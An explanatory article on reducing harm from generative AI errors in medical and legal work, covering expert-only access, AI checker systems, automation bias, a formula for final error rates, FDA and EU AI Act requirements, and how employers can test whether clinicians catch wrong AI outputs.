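# Expert users and AI checkers as safeguards against errors from generative AI in high-stakes work

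## What is proposed and how to count its errors

Doctors, lawyers and other professionals now put questions to generative AI systems in their ordinary work, and some of the answers are wrong. To guard against these errors, makers and buyers of these products commonly let only qualified people use them, have a second AI system check the output and warn the user when it seems doubtful, or do both. Whether such a safeguard reduces the number of errors is mostly a matter of counting, which takes a few lines of algebra.

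Nicholas Gavin, an emergency physician at Mount Sinai in New York, was working a night shift in the summer of 2025 when a patient came in with puzzling symptoms. Within seconds, two medical students and a resident were consulting OpenEvidence, a chatbot for physicians, according to the Miami Herald's *Have a thorny medical question?* (2026). The app summarizes the most likely diagnoses and lists the ones a doctor must not miss, each with links to research articles.

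Now suppose that on a different night a doctor asks a different chatbot for the likely diagnosis of a 58-year-old man with sudden chest pain that runs through to his back. The chatbot answers that he is having a heart attack, explains in a few tidy paragraphs how his age, pain and blood pressure fit, and recommends a blood thinner. The man actually has an aortic dissection, a tear in the wall of the body's main artery, and a blood thinner could kill him. The wording of the answer gives no sign that it is wrong.

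### The two safeguards

Expert-only access is a rule, enforced by the provider or the employer, that only expert users may use the product. An expert user is someone with the training or licence to do the task without the AI. OpenEvidence works this way. Its app is free to any physician in America whose status the government has verified, and the company counted 30 million questions and consultations in one month of 2026. The rule assumes that an expert will notice when an answer is wrong, which takes more than knowing the subject. The doctor in the invented case certainly knows what an aortic dissection is, but she may not think of it after reading several paragraphs about heart attacks.

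*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) points out that models cannot reliably signal their own uncertainty, "yet developers expect physicians to review and assume responsibility for every output."

An AI checker is a second AI process that reviews an output or decision and raises a warning, called a flag, when it looks doubtful. Checkers can be used during testing. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) describes automated tools that flag outputs that deviate from known patterns, so that experts can review those outputs instead of every one. A checker can also be part of the product. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) includes a design for a medication safety system that compares its answer with structured drug data and the patient's record, then signals when the danger is severe enough to require human confirmation.

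Here the assumption is that the checker makes mistakes on different cases from the first AI and the user, and that the user acts on its flags. A checker with the same blind spots adds little. If both conditions hold, a provider might reasonably treat the person and the checker together as the product's qualified user, a combined expert user, even where the person alone would miss too much. But a user who takes the absence of a flag as clearance may look less carefully than she would have without any checker.

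### What a wrong answer looks like

Invented facts are the best-known kind of wrong output. In *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025) had physicians annotate model answers about published case records. One fault the physicians marked was an "irregular pulse" that a model had wrongly listed among a patient's emergency department findings. The paper's classification also covers invented research, which in the chest pain case might be a citation to a trial that nobody ran.

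Omissions get less attention and probably do more damage. Wu and colleagues built their test, NOHARM, from 100 real requests for advice that physicians had sent to specialists, and had specialists rate 4,249 actions a doctor might take in response. Depending on the AI system, following the advice carried a potential for severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. Omissions made up more than 80% of those severe errors: the systems mostly failed by leaving out something the patient needed. (Doing nothing at all would have carried a potential for severe harm in 37% of cases, so even the worst system was some improvement on no advice.)

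An output can also have sound facts and a bad conclusion. OPB's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026) describes a study in which chatbots treated the illness as less serious than it was in 52% of emergency cases, even though they could often identify the condition. One hypothetical patient had diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, and was close to respiratory failure, but the chatbot did not direct the patient to an emergency department. Girish Nadkarni, who co-wrote the study, said that ChatGPT got textbook emergencies right, which suggests that users who test it on textbook cases will overrate it.

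These kinds of error overlap in practice. *Enhancing Guardrails for Safe and Secure Healthcare AI* (2024) notes that a wrong diagnosis often combines false facts, misread language and faulty clinical reasoning. It is simpler to count errors by asking whether the output as a whole would lead to the wrong decision.

Even then, a model has no single error rate. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported on a study that gave several chatbots 29 vignettes, which are written cases used in place of live patients. Some of the questions gave very little detail, such as what to do about a 30-year-old woman with abdominal pain. The chatbots tended to settle on a conclusion too early and got it wrong 80% of the time. The gap between that figure and the 2.9% for the best system in NOHARM comes largely from differences in the task and in what the researchers counted as an error. The models matter too, and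 newer ones have replaced many of those tested in 2025. Anyone who sets up a safeguard needs the error rate for their own task and product.

Experts are usually said to miss these errors partly because chatbots write fluently. *Misuse of AI chatbots tops annual list of health technology hazards*, from ECRI, an American non-profit that works on health care safety, describes chatbots that invented body parts and recommended unnecessary tests, all in the tone of a trusted expert. ECRI staff asked one chatbot whether a surgical team could place an electrosurgical return electrode, a pad that carries current back out of the patient's body, over the shoulder blade. The chatbot said this was appropriate. Fierce Healthcare's *ECRI flags misuse of AI chatbots as a top health tech hazard* adds that this placement would have put the patient at risk of burns. The Betsy Lehman Center's *AI chatbots top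 ECRI’s list of health technology hazards for 2026* explains that ECRI tested only general chatbots, not clinical products such as OpenEvidence. The examples therefore don't show how often clinical products fail.

A human colleague who is guessing tends to sound like it, so a confident tone is normally some evidence that the speaker is right, but it is much weaker evidence when it comes from a language model. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* argues that a fluent, coherent recommendation also reduces the effort people put into finding another interpretation, so they accept it more readily. That is plausible, but the evidence is thin. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of studies of clinicians working with AI, also calls the effect plausible, but none of the studies it identified had tested it directly. MDLinx's *Pastor says ChatGPT’s medical advice nearly killed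 him* mentions a 2026 study, still too early-stage to rely on heavily, in which AI advice raised users' confidence and made them less willing to admit uncertainty, particularly when the advice was wrong.

Sánchez offers a second explanation, also untested, that seems at least as important. Some outputs are easy to check. When software marks a spot on a mammogram, the radiologist looks at the spot. Checking a diagnosis written in prose takes much the same reasoning as reaching one from scratch. The difficulty also varies a good deal with the kind of error. A doctor can look up a suspicious citation in a minute, but to check a bad conclusion drawn from true facts, she has to redo the argument. An omission is even harder to catch, because the output contains no sentence that would make her suspicious.

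### Automation bias

Psychologists studied this problem in aircraft well before chatbots existed. In the 1990s, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots of aircraft with electronic displays fly scenarios in which the automation created opportunities for error. They used the term automation bias for errors that arise when people take automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing." It is the tendency to rely on automated advice, or on the absence of an automated alert, instead of checking for oneself.

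The definition covers two errors. A commission error is acting on wrong advice: the doctor gives the blood thinner. An omission error is missing a problem because the system did not mention it: she never orders the scan that would have shown the tear. (The vocabulary is a little awkward here. Wu and colleagues use "omission" for something the AI leaves out, and in the aviation literature it is something the human fails to notice. The first often leads to the second.)

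*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment that shows both errors. Eighty undergraduates did a screen task that imitated parts of flying an airliner. They kept a marker on a moving target while watching gauges and a map, and had to respond to 100 events over eight simulated flights. Half had an automated aid that announced events and recommended a response. Skitka's team told these participants that the aid was fallible and that the gauges and other instruments were always right. The aid stayed silent on six events and gave a wrong instruction on six others.

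Participants with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it did not flag, compared with 0.18 for participants without it. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, although the correct reading was on the same screen, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six.

Some of these people probably did not look at the gauges, but others may have looked and still followed the machine. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, which applies the same two errors to software that warns doctors about drug interactions, cites experiments in which some people made commission errors even after they had viewed the information that contradicted the advice. If that happens often, links to sources and a reminder to check them will only help some users.

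The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked on an annotation task with AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra work, or when they already had a favourable view of AI.

Over-reliance means following the AI when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right, whatever the cause. Automation bias is one cause of over-reliance. Ignorance is another, and expert-only access is meant to prevent it. The distinction goes back to a 1997 paper by Parasuraman and Riley on the "misuse" and "disuse" of automation. Under-reliance is rarely in the news, but it harms patients too. In a randomised study of 101 physicians, Wu and colleagues found that doctors with AI assistance frequently left out valuable recommendations the AI had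 given them. A safeguard that makes users more suspicious can reduce over-reliance and worsen under-reliance, so an error count has to include both.

### The formula

Three rates are enough to calculate how often the user's final decision is wrong. Let p be the AI's error rate, the share of its outputs that are wrong. Let c be the catch rate, the share of wrong AI outputs after which the user's final decision is right. Let w be the spoil rate, the share of right AI outputs after which the user's final decision is wrong. An error counts as caught only if the final decision is right, so a doctor who rejects the AI's wrong diagnosis of heart attack but settles on pneumonia, which is also wrong, has not caught the error.

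A final decision can be wrong in only two ways. Either the AI was wrong and the user did not catch it, which happens in a share p(1 − c) of all cases, or the AI was right and the user spoiled it, which happens in a share (1 − p)w. Adding them gives

**final error rate = p(1 − c) + (1 − p)w**

The formula gives sensible results for two extreme users. A user who accepts everything has c = 0 and w = 0, so the final error rate is p. A user who ignores the AI has her own error rate, e. If she is equally likely to make a mistake whether the AI was right or wrong, then c = 1 − e and w = e, and the formula gives e.

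The user and the AI together beat the expert alone if

**p(1 − c) + (1 − p)w < e**

and they beat the AI alone if the same sum is below p. In the second case, writing p(1 − c) as p − pc and taking p from both sides leaves

**(1 − p)w < pc**

The left side represents the errors the user adds, and the right side represents the errors the user removes. Review improves on the AI's output only if the user removes more errors than they add.

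If an AI is wrong 10% of the time, it gives 100 wrong answers in 1,000 cases. A user who catches 60% of the wrong answers (c = 60%) misses 40. If the user also changes 5% of the 900 right answers to wrong ones (w = 5%), that adds 45 errors. The total is 85 errors, or 8.5%, which is better than the AI's 10%.

If the same user works with a better AI that is wrong 3% of the time, the AI gives 30 wrong answers in 1,000 cases. The user catches 18 of them and misses 12. The user also changes 5% of the 970 right answers to wrong ones, which adds 48.5 errors. The total is 60.5 errors, or 6.05%, about twice the error rate of the AI alone.

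The user is exactly as careful in both examples. What changed is that a better AI leaves fewer errors to catch and more right answers to spoil. For these values of c and w the break-even point is p = w/(w + c), about 7.7%, and below it the review does net harm compared with leaving the AI's answer alone. Nor does further improvement in the AI rescue the arrangement: as p approaches zero the final error rate approaches w, which is 5%. (Whether anyone should let an AI work alone in medicine is a separate dispute, with more in it than error rates.)

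The two tests can also give opposite results. An expert who errs in 7% of cases unaided would err in 8.5% with the weaker AI, which is worse than she would do alone but better than the AI alone. With the stronger AI she would err in 6.05%, which is better than she would do alone but worse than the AI alone. So "expert review works" could be true or false of the same product, depending on the comparison, and a buyer should ask the seller which comparison is meant.

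The formula can be applied to real behaviour using the data from Skitka's experiment, if silence counts as a wrong output. The aid failed on 12 of 100 events, so p is 12%. Participants with the aid responded correctly to 83.03 of the 88 events on which it was right and to 88.67 of the 100 overall, so they caught 5.64 of the 12 failures. That makes c about 47% and w about 5.6%. Their final error rate was 11.33%, compared with 16.32% for participants without the aid and 12% for the aid by itself. The combination therefore passed both tests, the second by less than one event in a hundred. The participants were students doing a monitoring task, and the figures do not transfer to doctors. But they do show that people can display strong automation bias and still make fewer errors overall than people with no aid, so evidence of the bias is not enough to reject a product.

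An AI checker affects both c and w in the formula. Flagging wrong outputs should raise c, while failing to flag them may lower it. Flagging right outputs may raise w by leading the user to abandon a good answer. A seller who reports only how many wrong outputs the checker flags gives the buyer only part of the information needed for the calculation.

For simplicity, this count treats all errors as equal, so a missed aortic dissection counts the same as a needless blood test. Wu and colleagues weight errors by severity in their scoring, and a hospital could similarly add up harm instead of counting cases. This may change the ranking. If the 18 errors the user catches in the second example are mostly deadly and the 48.5 she adds are mostly trivial, the review is worth having despite the higher count.

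The other, more serious simplification is that the worked examples hold c and w constant while p changes. Later evidence shows that they change too. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* describes people as least likely to catch errors when the system has been generally reliable, when they have several tasks at once, and when they are at the end of a shift. If so, a better AI lowers its users' catch rate. It may also lower their spoil rate, since users who trust the system overrule it less. Suppose that with the 3% AI the catch rate drops to 30% and the spoil rate to 1%. The final error rate is then 3.07%, so the expert's review leaves it almost unchanged. Bengio and colleagues add that the size of the bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and how far people are accountable for the result. A catch rate from a study in which the AI was wrong 30% of the time may therefore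 be a poor guide to the catch rate for a product that is wrong 3% of the time.

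## Restricting a product to expert users

A provider that wants to admit only expert users has to find out who they are. In American medicine the usual test is the National Provider Identifier, or NPI, a ten-digit number that the federal government issues to health care providers, mainly for billing. In its app store listing, OpenEvidence asks for an NPI and requires users to verify their professional status before they start. The CU Anschutz library, which serves a medical campus in Colorado, explains the steps. A physician, nurse practitioner, pharmacist or dentist types in the number. A medical student gives a school and a graduation date and uploads proof, such as a photo of an ID badge or a letter from a faculty member. (Students can't yet do the work unsupervised, so they are not really expert users. Two of the three people consulting the app on Gavin's night shift were students.)

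An NPI alone is weak evidence that a user is a licensed clinician. Anyone can look up a doctor's number in the government's online registry, so entering a valid one doesn't show who the user is unless the provider also checks that the number is hers. The registry also carries a notice that having an NPI does not prove that the holder has a licence. OpenEvidence's *Network Terms of Use* (2025) commit the company to little checking: "We may attempt to verify the accuracy of the Registration Information." The terms forbid impersonation and shared passwords, but they also include a paragraph telling consumers who get in anyway to consult a physician. That paragraph may be only a legal precaution, but such access doesn't seem very unlikely.

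The rule has not always kept out people without credentials. In Mount Sinai's *OpenEvidence as Learning Tool*, a librarian with no NPI reports being able to run two searches a day in the spring of 2024. *Does the Library subscribe to Open Evidence?* (Hoy, 2026) told Mayo Clinic staff in March that nobody could search without an account. In May, Gizmodo's *Your Doctor Is Most Likely Consulting This Free AI Chatbot, Report Says*, as copied on SoylentNews, reported that people who are not doctors could try the product without one. The company may have changed its policy in between, or one of the two reports may be mistaken. A hospital that plans to rely on a provider's access rule should spend five minutes having someone without credentials try to get in.

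OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Clinicians* describes a stricter check for a separate version of ChatGPT that is free to physicians, nurse practitioners, physician assistants and pharmacists in the United States. Applicants need a National Provider Identifier (NPI) and a licence that an outside verification company can confirm. This should keep out anyone whose licence has lapsed by the time they enrol, but OpenAI mentions no later check. Doximity, an online network for American clinicians that also offers AI tools, verifies every member and blocks unverified accounts from its features.

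The other common arrangement is an employer account, where the employer decides which staff get a login. OpenAI sells hospitals ChatGPT for Healthcare, which includes central administration. Legal AI mostly works this way too. Harvey, for example, sells to law firms and corporate legal departments. An employer knows things that a provider can't easily find out, such as which ward a nurse works on and whether she left last month. But an employer account restricts access to experts only if the employer gives logins to experts alone. OpenAI describes ChatGPT for Healthcare as a product for clinicians, administrators and researchers, and a law firm can give a login to a trainee as easily as to a partner.

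Employers may also decide on a product only after their staff have started using it. Steve Lohr reported in The New York Times in June 2026 that when Mount Sinai's executives met OpenEvidence's leaders in 2025, they learned that a third of the hospital system's 9,000 doctors already used the product regularly. Avvenire's *Tutte i nodi di OpenEvidence* (2026) describes the same sequence at NYU Langone, another New York system, which formally adopted the product after its clinicians had begun using it. Until then, the provider's check was the only restriction on who could use the product, and the hospitals had no part in setting it.

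### What American law requires

American law gives sellers a strong reason to restrict medical products to professionals, largely unrelated to how often professionals catch errors. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. In 2016 Congress exempted some software that helps clinicians make decisions. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), nonbinding guidance issued on January 29 to replace a version three weeks old, explains how the agency reads the exemption in the binding statute.

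Software escapes the device rules only if it meets all four of these conditions:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals such as the trace from a heart monitor.
2. It works with medical information, such as a patient's symptoms and test results, or published studies and guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional.
4. It enables that professional to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that she does not rely primarily on the software.

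The third condition concerns the user. If the software gives recommendations to patients or caregivers, FDA treats it as a device, although the agency chooses not to enforce the rules for some low-risk products. The same model in the same chat window can therefore be a device or not, depending on whom the maker intends it for. A seller may limit a product to clinicians to protect patients or to avoid the cost of a device application, and a buyer can't tell which from the restriction alone.

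The fourth condition bears most directly on missed errors. FDA recommends that the maker meet it by describing in plain language how it built and tested the software, what data the software relied on and how it performed in clinical studies. FDA also recommends that the output show what is missing or unexpected in the patient's information. A doctor who knows that a scan result is missing is better able to question a diagnosis made without it.

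FDA bases this partly on automation bias, which it divides into the same errors of commission and omission that the aviation researchers used. It says the bias gets worse under time pressure, because the user can't adequately consider other information. Software intended for a critical, time-sensitive decision therefore fails the fourth condition, whatever its maker discloses. In one of the agency's examples, FDA does not intend to regulate as a device software that predicts a patient's future risk of heart trouble from weight, smoking and blood tests, but it does intend to regulate the same software if it predicts the risk over the next 24 hours. National Law Review, discussing the January 6 version, noted that "time-critical" could cover a great many health care settings. The man with the aortic dissection is certainly in one of them. But the rule depends on the maker's intention, and a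 general reference app does not obviously become a device because a resident consults it in an emergency department.

FDA has also relaxed its position on software that gives a single answer. In principle, a specific diagnosis or directive fails the third condition, under which software should offer options. The agency now says it won't enforce the device rules where only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. For example, a tool may offer a single diagnosis when the alternatives are highly improbable. This is sensible for a good tool, but it means the software determines, at the moment of use, which alternatives are improbable. The chatbot that answered "heart attack" also gave a single diagnosis, and a doctor who saw only that answer would have had no prompt to consider a tear in the aorta.

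The fourth condition is about whether the software lets users review the basis of a recommendation. FDA notes that some developers may need usability tests to find this out, but it sets no minimum share of wrong outputs that users must catch. Doctors may have links to the sources and not follow them. In the same reposted article, Gizmodo relays an NBC News finding that most of the doctors interviewed opened the cited sources only when a result was unexpected. They understandably do this to save time, but it makes them least likely to check a wrong answer that looks right.

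### What European law will require

For "high-risk" systems, the European Union's AI Act puts more of the burden on the organisation that uses the system. According to Taylor Wessing's *The Life Sciences Legal Lens* (2026), AI medical devices and clinical decision support will in many cases fall into that category. Most AI used in legal work won't, because the Act lists AI that helps judges research and interpret the law but not a private law firm's research tool.

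Article 14 of the Act requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The people who oversee it must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much, which the article calls automation bias by name. (Awareness is a modest demand: Skitka's participants knew that their aid was fallible.)

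Article 26 requires the deployer, which would usually be the hospital, to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. This is better than a licence check in one respect, because it requires each person assigned to be competent to oversee the particular system. It doesn't specify how to establish that competence.

Neither duty applies yet, because the EU postponed both in an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, which entered into force on July 27, 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, and August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

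OpenEvidence had left the UK and EU by then. Telecare Aware's *OpenEvidence app access terminated in the UK and EU* traces the news to April 28, 2026. In its notice, reproduced in hlrnet's *OpenEvidence*, the company blames "mounting regulatory uncertainty" and names the AI Act. The postponement does not seem to have changed the company's decision. Its terms still excluded the UK, the EU and the rest of the European Economic Area on November 4, according to iatroX's *OpenEvidence outside the US* (2026). (iatroX sells a competing product, but the terms are easy to check.) A cardiologist in Lyon therefore can't use the product, while a second-year medical student in Denver can, so the rule does not select users by their ability to catch mistakes.

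### What happens when anyone can ask

The case for restricting a product to experts depends on lay users doing badly when they use it themselves. The best test so far is a randomised trial from Oxford, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean et al., 2026). The researchers gave 1,298 people in Britain vignettes about someone with a health problem, from a set of ten that doctors had written. Each participant had to name the conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, on a scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group, who could use whatever they would normally use at home. For most of the control group, that was a search engine.

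When given the vignettes directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%. They did no better than the control group on either measure.

In the transcripts, many users left out symptoms that were in the vignette, as patients often do with doctors. A doctor would usually ask about them, but these models often didn't. The model mentioned a relevant condition in around two-thirds of conversations or somewhat more, but usually among other suggestions, and users often failed to include the right one in their final answer. Two users described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in much the same words, but the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

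These two failures enter the formula for final error in different places. An incomplete question makes the AI wrong more often, so it raises p. An answer that contains the right condition, followed by a final decision that doesn't, adds to the spoil rate w. If the model named a relevant condition in about 68% of conversations and users ended with one in at most 34.5%, then they lost it in roughly half of the conversations where they had been offered it. (This counts an output as right if a relevant condition appears anywhere in it, which is generous to the model.)

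So the model's error rate partly depends on who is asking. The usual argument for restricting access is that experts will catch wrong answers, which is a claim about c. The Oxford results suggest that experts may also get fewer wrong answers in the first place, because they know which details matter and include them in the question. This advantage may be as large as the first. Experts should also be better at picking the right condition from a list. The trial can't confirm either of these further advantages because it had no group of doctors. It shows that lay users failed to use most of the knowledge in the models, but not how much of it professionals would have used.

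The models in the trial are also old. According to *OpenAI faces mounting lawsuits, state scrutiny over ChatGPT Health* in Becker's Hospital Review, OpenAI has since retired GPT-4o from public use and claims that its newer models are better at recognising urgent cases and communicating uncertainty. A chatbot that asks good follow-up questions might fix much of the first failure. But higher scores on medical tests are poor evidence that newer models have fixed it, because Bean and colleagues found that neither standard medical benchmarks nor conversations with simulated patients predicted how real people would fare.

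Newer tests of consumer chatbots have mostly not included lay users. The study of emergencies that Nadkarni co-wrote measured the advice chatbots gave when researchers described the cases. It provides more recent evidence that the advice can be dangerous, but little about how lay users describe their symptoms or respond to the advice. Someone who leaves out a symptom might get worse advice than the researchers did, and someone frightened enough might go to hospital whatever the chatbot says.

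### Problems with the argument for restriction

Even if lay users do badly with a product, requiring a licence may not select people who do well. A licence shows that someone once met the standard for a profession. OpenEvidence advertises coverage of 160 medical specialties, and no doctor is trained in more than a few of them. A dermatologist or dentist with a question about heart failure passes the same licence check as a cardiologist.

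The mismatch is probably worse than it would be if people asked questions at random, because doctors look things up when they are unsure. They therefore disproportionately ask the product about things they know less well. Suppose an AI answers 100 of 1,000 questions wrongly, and a doctor catches 60% of the wrong answers within her field and 20% of those outside it. These figures are invented and don't show how often clinicians really accept wrong advice. If she asks only about her field, she misses 40 errors. If half her questions and half the errors fall outside it, she misses 60, though she holds the same licence in both cases.

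FDA comes close to making this point in one of its examples, a tool that lists treatments for kidney failure. The tool's intended user is a professional with enough time and training to understand the practice guidelines behind the recommendations. Like Article 26, this describes a person in relation to a task. An NPI check doesn't test whether a user has that time and training.

The second problem is where excluded people go. Suppose that lay users would reach the wrong decision in a share f of cases with the restricted product, and in a share g with whatever they use instead. Locking them out lowers the total number of errors only if

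**f > g**

In the Oxford trial, people with a chatbot did no better than people without one, who mostly used a search engine. Denying those participants access to the chatbots would not have hurt them on average and might have helped a little. But someone who is denied access to OpenEvidence in 2026 can use ChatGPT instead. More than 40 million Americans ask ChatGPT a health question every day, according to an OpenAI count that Becker's Hospital Review repeats. If both products are chatbots of similar quality, f and g are about equal and the restriction changes very little for the public, though the resulting errors are no longer attributed to the restricted product.

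The open alternative may be better. TechTarget's *OpenEvidence adds real-time evidence quality grading to AI* describes a study published in Nature Medicine in June 2026, in which general models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 could outperform OpenEvidence and another clinicians' tool on several medical benchmarks. OpenEvidence objected that the benchmarks were unsuited to judging such tools, that the researchers had a conflict of interest, and that they had paid too little attention to whether the models had already been exposed to the test questions. The last objection is serious for any benchmark. These scores are again for models without lay users, so they can't show whether f is larger than g, but they make it hard to assume that a product is safer just because it is restricted.

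Restricting one product to professionals may do little to keep the public from AI medical advice if the same company also offers a consumer version. OpenAI verifies licences for ChatGPT for Clinicians, but in late July 2026 it widened public access to ChatGPT Health, which lets consumers connect their medical records to the chatbot. Days earlier, a former pastor had sued the company, claiming that ChatGPT played down symptoms of what proved to be a near-fatal clot in his lungs. The professional version offers cited medical sources, help with paperwork, continuing-education credits and an optional privacy agreement for patient data. These are good reasons to offer clinicians their own product, but a hospital should not assume that the licence check keeps the public from getting medical advice from AI.

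Restriction also removes benefits. In the test by Wu and colleagues, even the worst system was safer than doing nothing, and a person who can't get an appointment may have no alternative to a chatbot. The test cases came from doctors and included details that a patient might leave out, so the results are probably better than a patient would get. Still, f > g is less likely to hold for someone with no other source of advice than for someone with a good clinic nearby.

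Some of the people shut out could make the product safer. UBC Wiki's *Open Evidence* quotes Michelle Kraft, a medical librarian who could not examine OpenEvidence's sources or the precision of its searches because she had no National Provider Identifier. Librarians are trained to do this, and clinicians often ask them which tools to trust. A provider could easily fix this by giving evaluators their own accounts while keeping the rule for everyone else.

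(Some providers also restrict access to keep dangerous capabilities from people who would misuse them deliberately, but that is a different problem, because there the user wants the harmful output and a skilled user may be more dangerous than an unskilled one.)

Expert-only access still keeps out people who, on the Oxford evidence, lose much of the value of the answers, and it probably improves the questions. But it would be more effective if access depended on the task as well as the user's licence. A hospital that controls its own accounts could let pharmacists use a product to check drug interactions but not to read up on unfamiliar diagnoses, or it could require a specialist to confirm any answer outside the user's field. These rules would take time to follow, and doctors who already have a free app on their phones may use that instead. Even with such rules, the employer is guessing from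 someone's job how often she will notice that an answer is wrong. The employer can measure this instead by giving her some wrong answers and counting how many she catches.

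## Testing whether users catch wrong outputs

An employer can run this test without involving patients. Clinicians work through cases for which the employer knows the right answers. Each case comes with an AI output, and some of the outputs are wrong. Graders then compare the clinicians' final decisions with the right answers. Small choices in the test's design can change how careful the same clinicians appear to be.

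A trial from Spain illustrates most of these choices. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, had 13 family doctors from Madrid's public health service each hold 20 spoken consultations with simulated patients, played by a language model. In 140 of the 260 consultations, picked at random, a separate AI assistant listened in and showed the doctor likely diagnoses and useful questions while she was still talking to the patient. In the other 120 she saw no suggestions. After each consultation the doctor submitted up to three diagnoses. (The paper lists the assistant's maker, Medsys AI, among its authors' affiliations. The data and code are public.)

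### Choosing the comparison

The formula for final error requires up to four sets of results on the same cases. Users working alone give e, and the AI's outputs alone give p. Users with the AI give c and w, and a further group with both the AI and a checker shows how much the checker changes c and w. The AI-alone figure is easier to get because it requires graders but no users. An employer who can test only two groups of users should compare users with and without the AI when deciding whether to buy it, or AI users with and without the checker when deciding whether to add one.

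Users working without the AI should have the resources they normally have at work. The Madrid doctors had to work without reference works, internet searches and colleagues, and the paper acknowledges that this may have exaggerated the benefit of the AI.

### Choosing the cases and the errors

Cusacovich and colleagues deliberately used 40 difficult vignettes. In an exploratory analysis, the AI raised accuracy by about 44 percentage points on the hardest quarter of cases and lowered it by about 8 points on the easiest quarter. These figures are rough, because the study measured difficulty by how poorly the unassisted doctors in the same trial did, which tends to exaggerate such contrasts. Still, a test made up only of hard cases probably overstates the product's benefit, so an employer should include ordinary cases too.

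Testers can use the AI's own errors or plant wrong outputs on purpose. The Madrid trial relied on the assistant's own errors. Its leading suggestion was wrong in 98 of the 260 consultations. These were real errors, but an AI's own errors tend to fall on hard cases, where doctors also go wrong without help. Planting errors lets testers show half the users a right output and the other half a wrong output for the same case, so the case's difficulty can't explain any difference between the two groups' results.

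The best errors to plant are probably ones the product made in earlier use. Errors that researchers invent may be too obvious, such as a blood thinner for a sprained wrist, which every doctor would reject. The set should include omissions, which made up most of the severe errors in NOHARM. Users should know that the AI can be wrong, as they would at work, but not how often or where. Afterwards, the testers should tell them which outputs were wrong, so that nobody still believes one when they return to work.

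### Blinding the graders

Graders must decide whether a doctor's diagnosis is close enough to the right answer to count, and they may be more lenient or more severe if they know the doctor had AI help. In Madrid, three family doctors graded the diagnoses without knowing which consultations had been assisted. To hide this, the assistant also ran in the background of the unassisted consultations, so the graders received AI suggestions for every case. Their agreement was high (a kappa of 0.90, where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect), and the majority decided. The rules for what counted as a match were fixed in advance, which matters as much as the blinding.

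### Why average accuracy misleads

The Madrid doctors included a correct diagnosis among their three in 74.6% of consultations with the AI and 62.3% without it, after adjustment for differences between doctors and cases. The 95% confidence interval for the gain is 2.7 to 22.6 percentage points. For the first diagnosis alone, the gain was 9.2 points, which could be due to chance.

An average like this combines consultations in which the AI was right with ones in which it was wrong. The proportion of each depends on the cases the testers chose, so the average partly reflects that choice.

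*Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 200 people recruited online judged whether hotel reviews were fake, first alone and then after seeing an AI's verdict. The AI was 86% accurate, but the researchers picked the reviews so that half of its verdicts were wrong. With this selection, the AI appeared not to help participants who saw its verdict without an explanation. Their accuracy went from 55.5% before the advice to 53.9% after it.

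Schemmer and colleagues therefore report two other measures. Relative AI reliance is how often users adopt right advice when their own first answer was wrong:

**relative AI reliance = switches to right advice ÷ cases where the user was first wrong and the advice was right**

Relative self-reliance is how often they keep a right answer against wrong advice:

**relative self-reliance = right answers kept ÷ cases where the user was first right and the advice was wrong**

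Both leave out cases where the user and the AI agree from the start. As *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out, a user who gives the same answer as the AI may have relied on it or reached that answer independently.

The participants scored 29.6% on the first measure and 71.9% on the second, which means they switched to the AI's verdict in 29.6% of disagreements when it was right and in 28.1% when it was wrong. They were reluctant to change their minds, and whether the AI was right made almost no difference. Schemmer and colleagues take the 71.9% as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice fairly well, which seems too generous. In a task with two possible answers, the two measures add up to 100% for anyone who switches at random, however often they switch, so only the excess over 100% is evidence that the user can tell good advice from bad.

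*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) formally distinguishes two kinds of loss. One comes from following the AI too often or too seldom, and the other from following it in the wrong cases. Telling users how accurate the AI is may correct how often they follow it, but it doesn't help them identify which answers are wrong.

The two measures also lead back to the catch rate c and the spoil rate w. Let a be the users' accuracy before they see any advice. If a is the same whether the AI is right or wrong, and users who already agree with the AI never change their answer, then

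**c = a × relative self-reliance**

**w = (1 − a) × (1 − relative AI reliance)**

For the hotel reviews, this gives c of about 40% and w of about 31%. With p at 50%, the formula for final error predicts 54% accuracy, very close to what the experiment found. With p at 14%, the AI's real error rate, it predicts about 65%, which is better than the 55.5% people managed alone but far worse than the AI's 86%. An employer can do the same calculation with its own product's error rate and the catch and spoil rates from its own test, though those two rates may change when errors become rarer.

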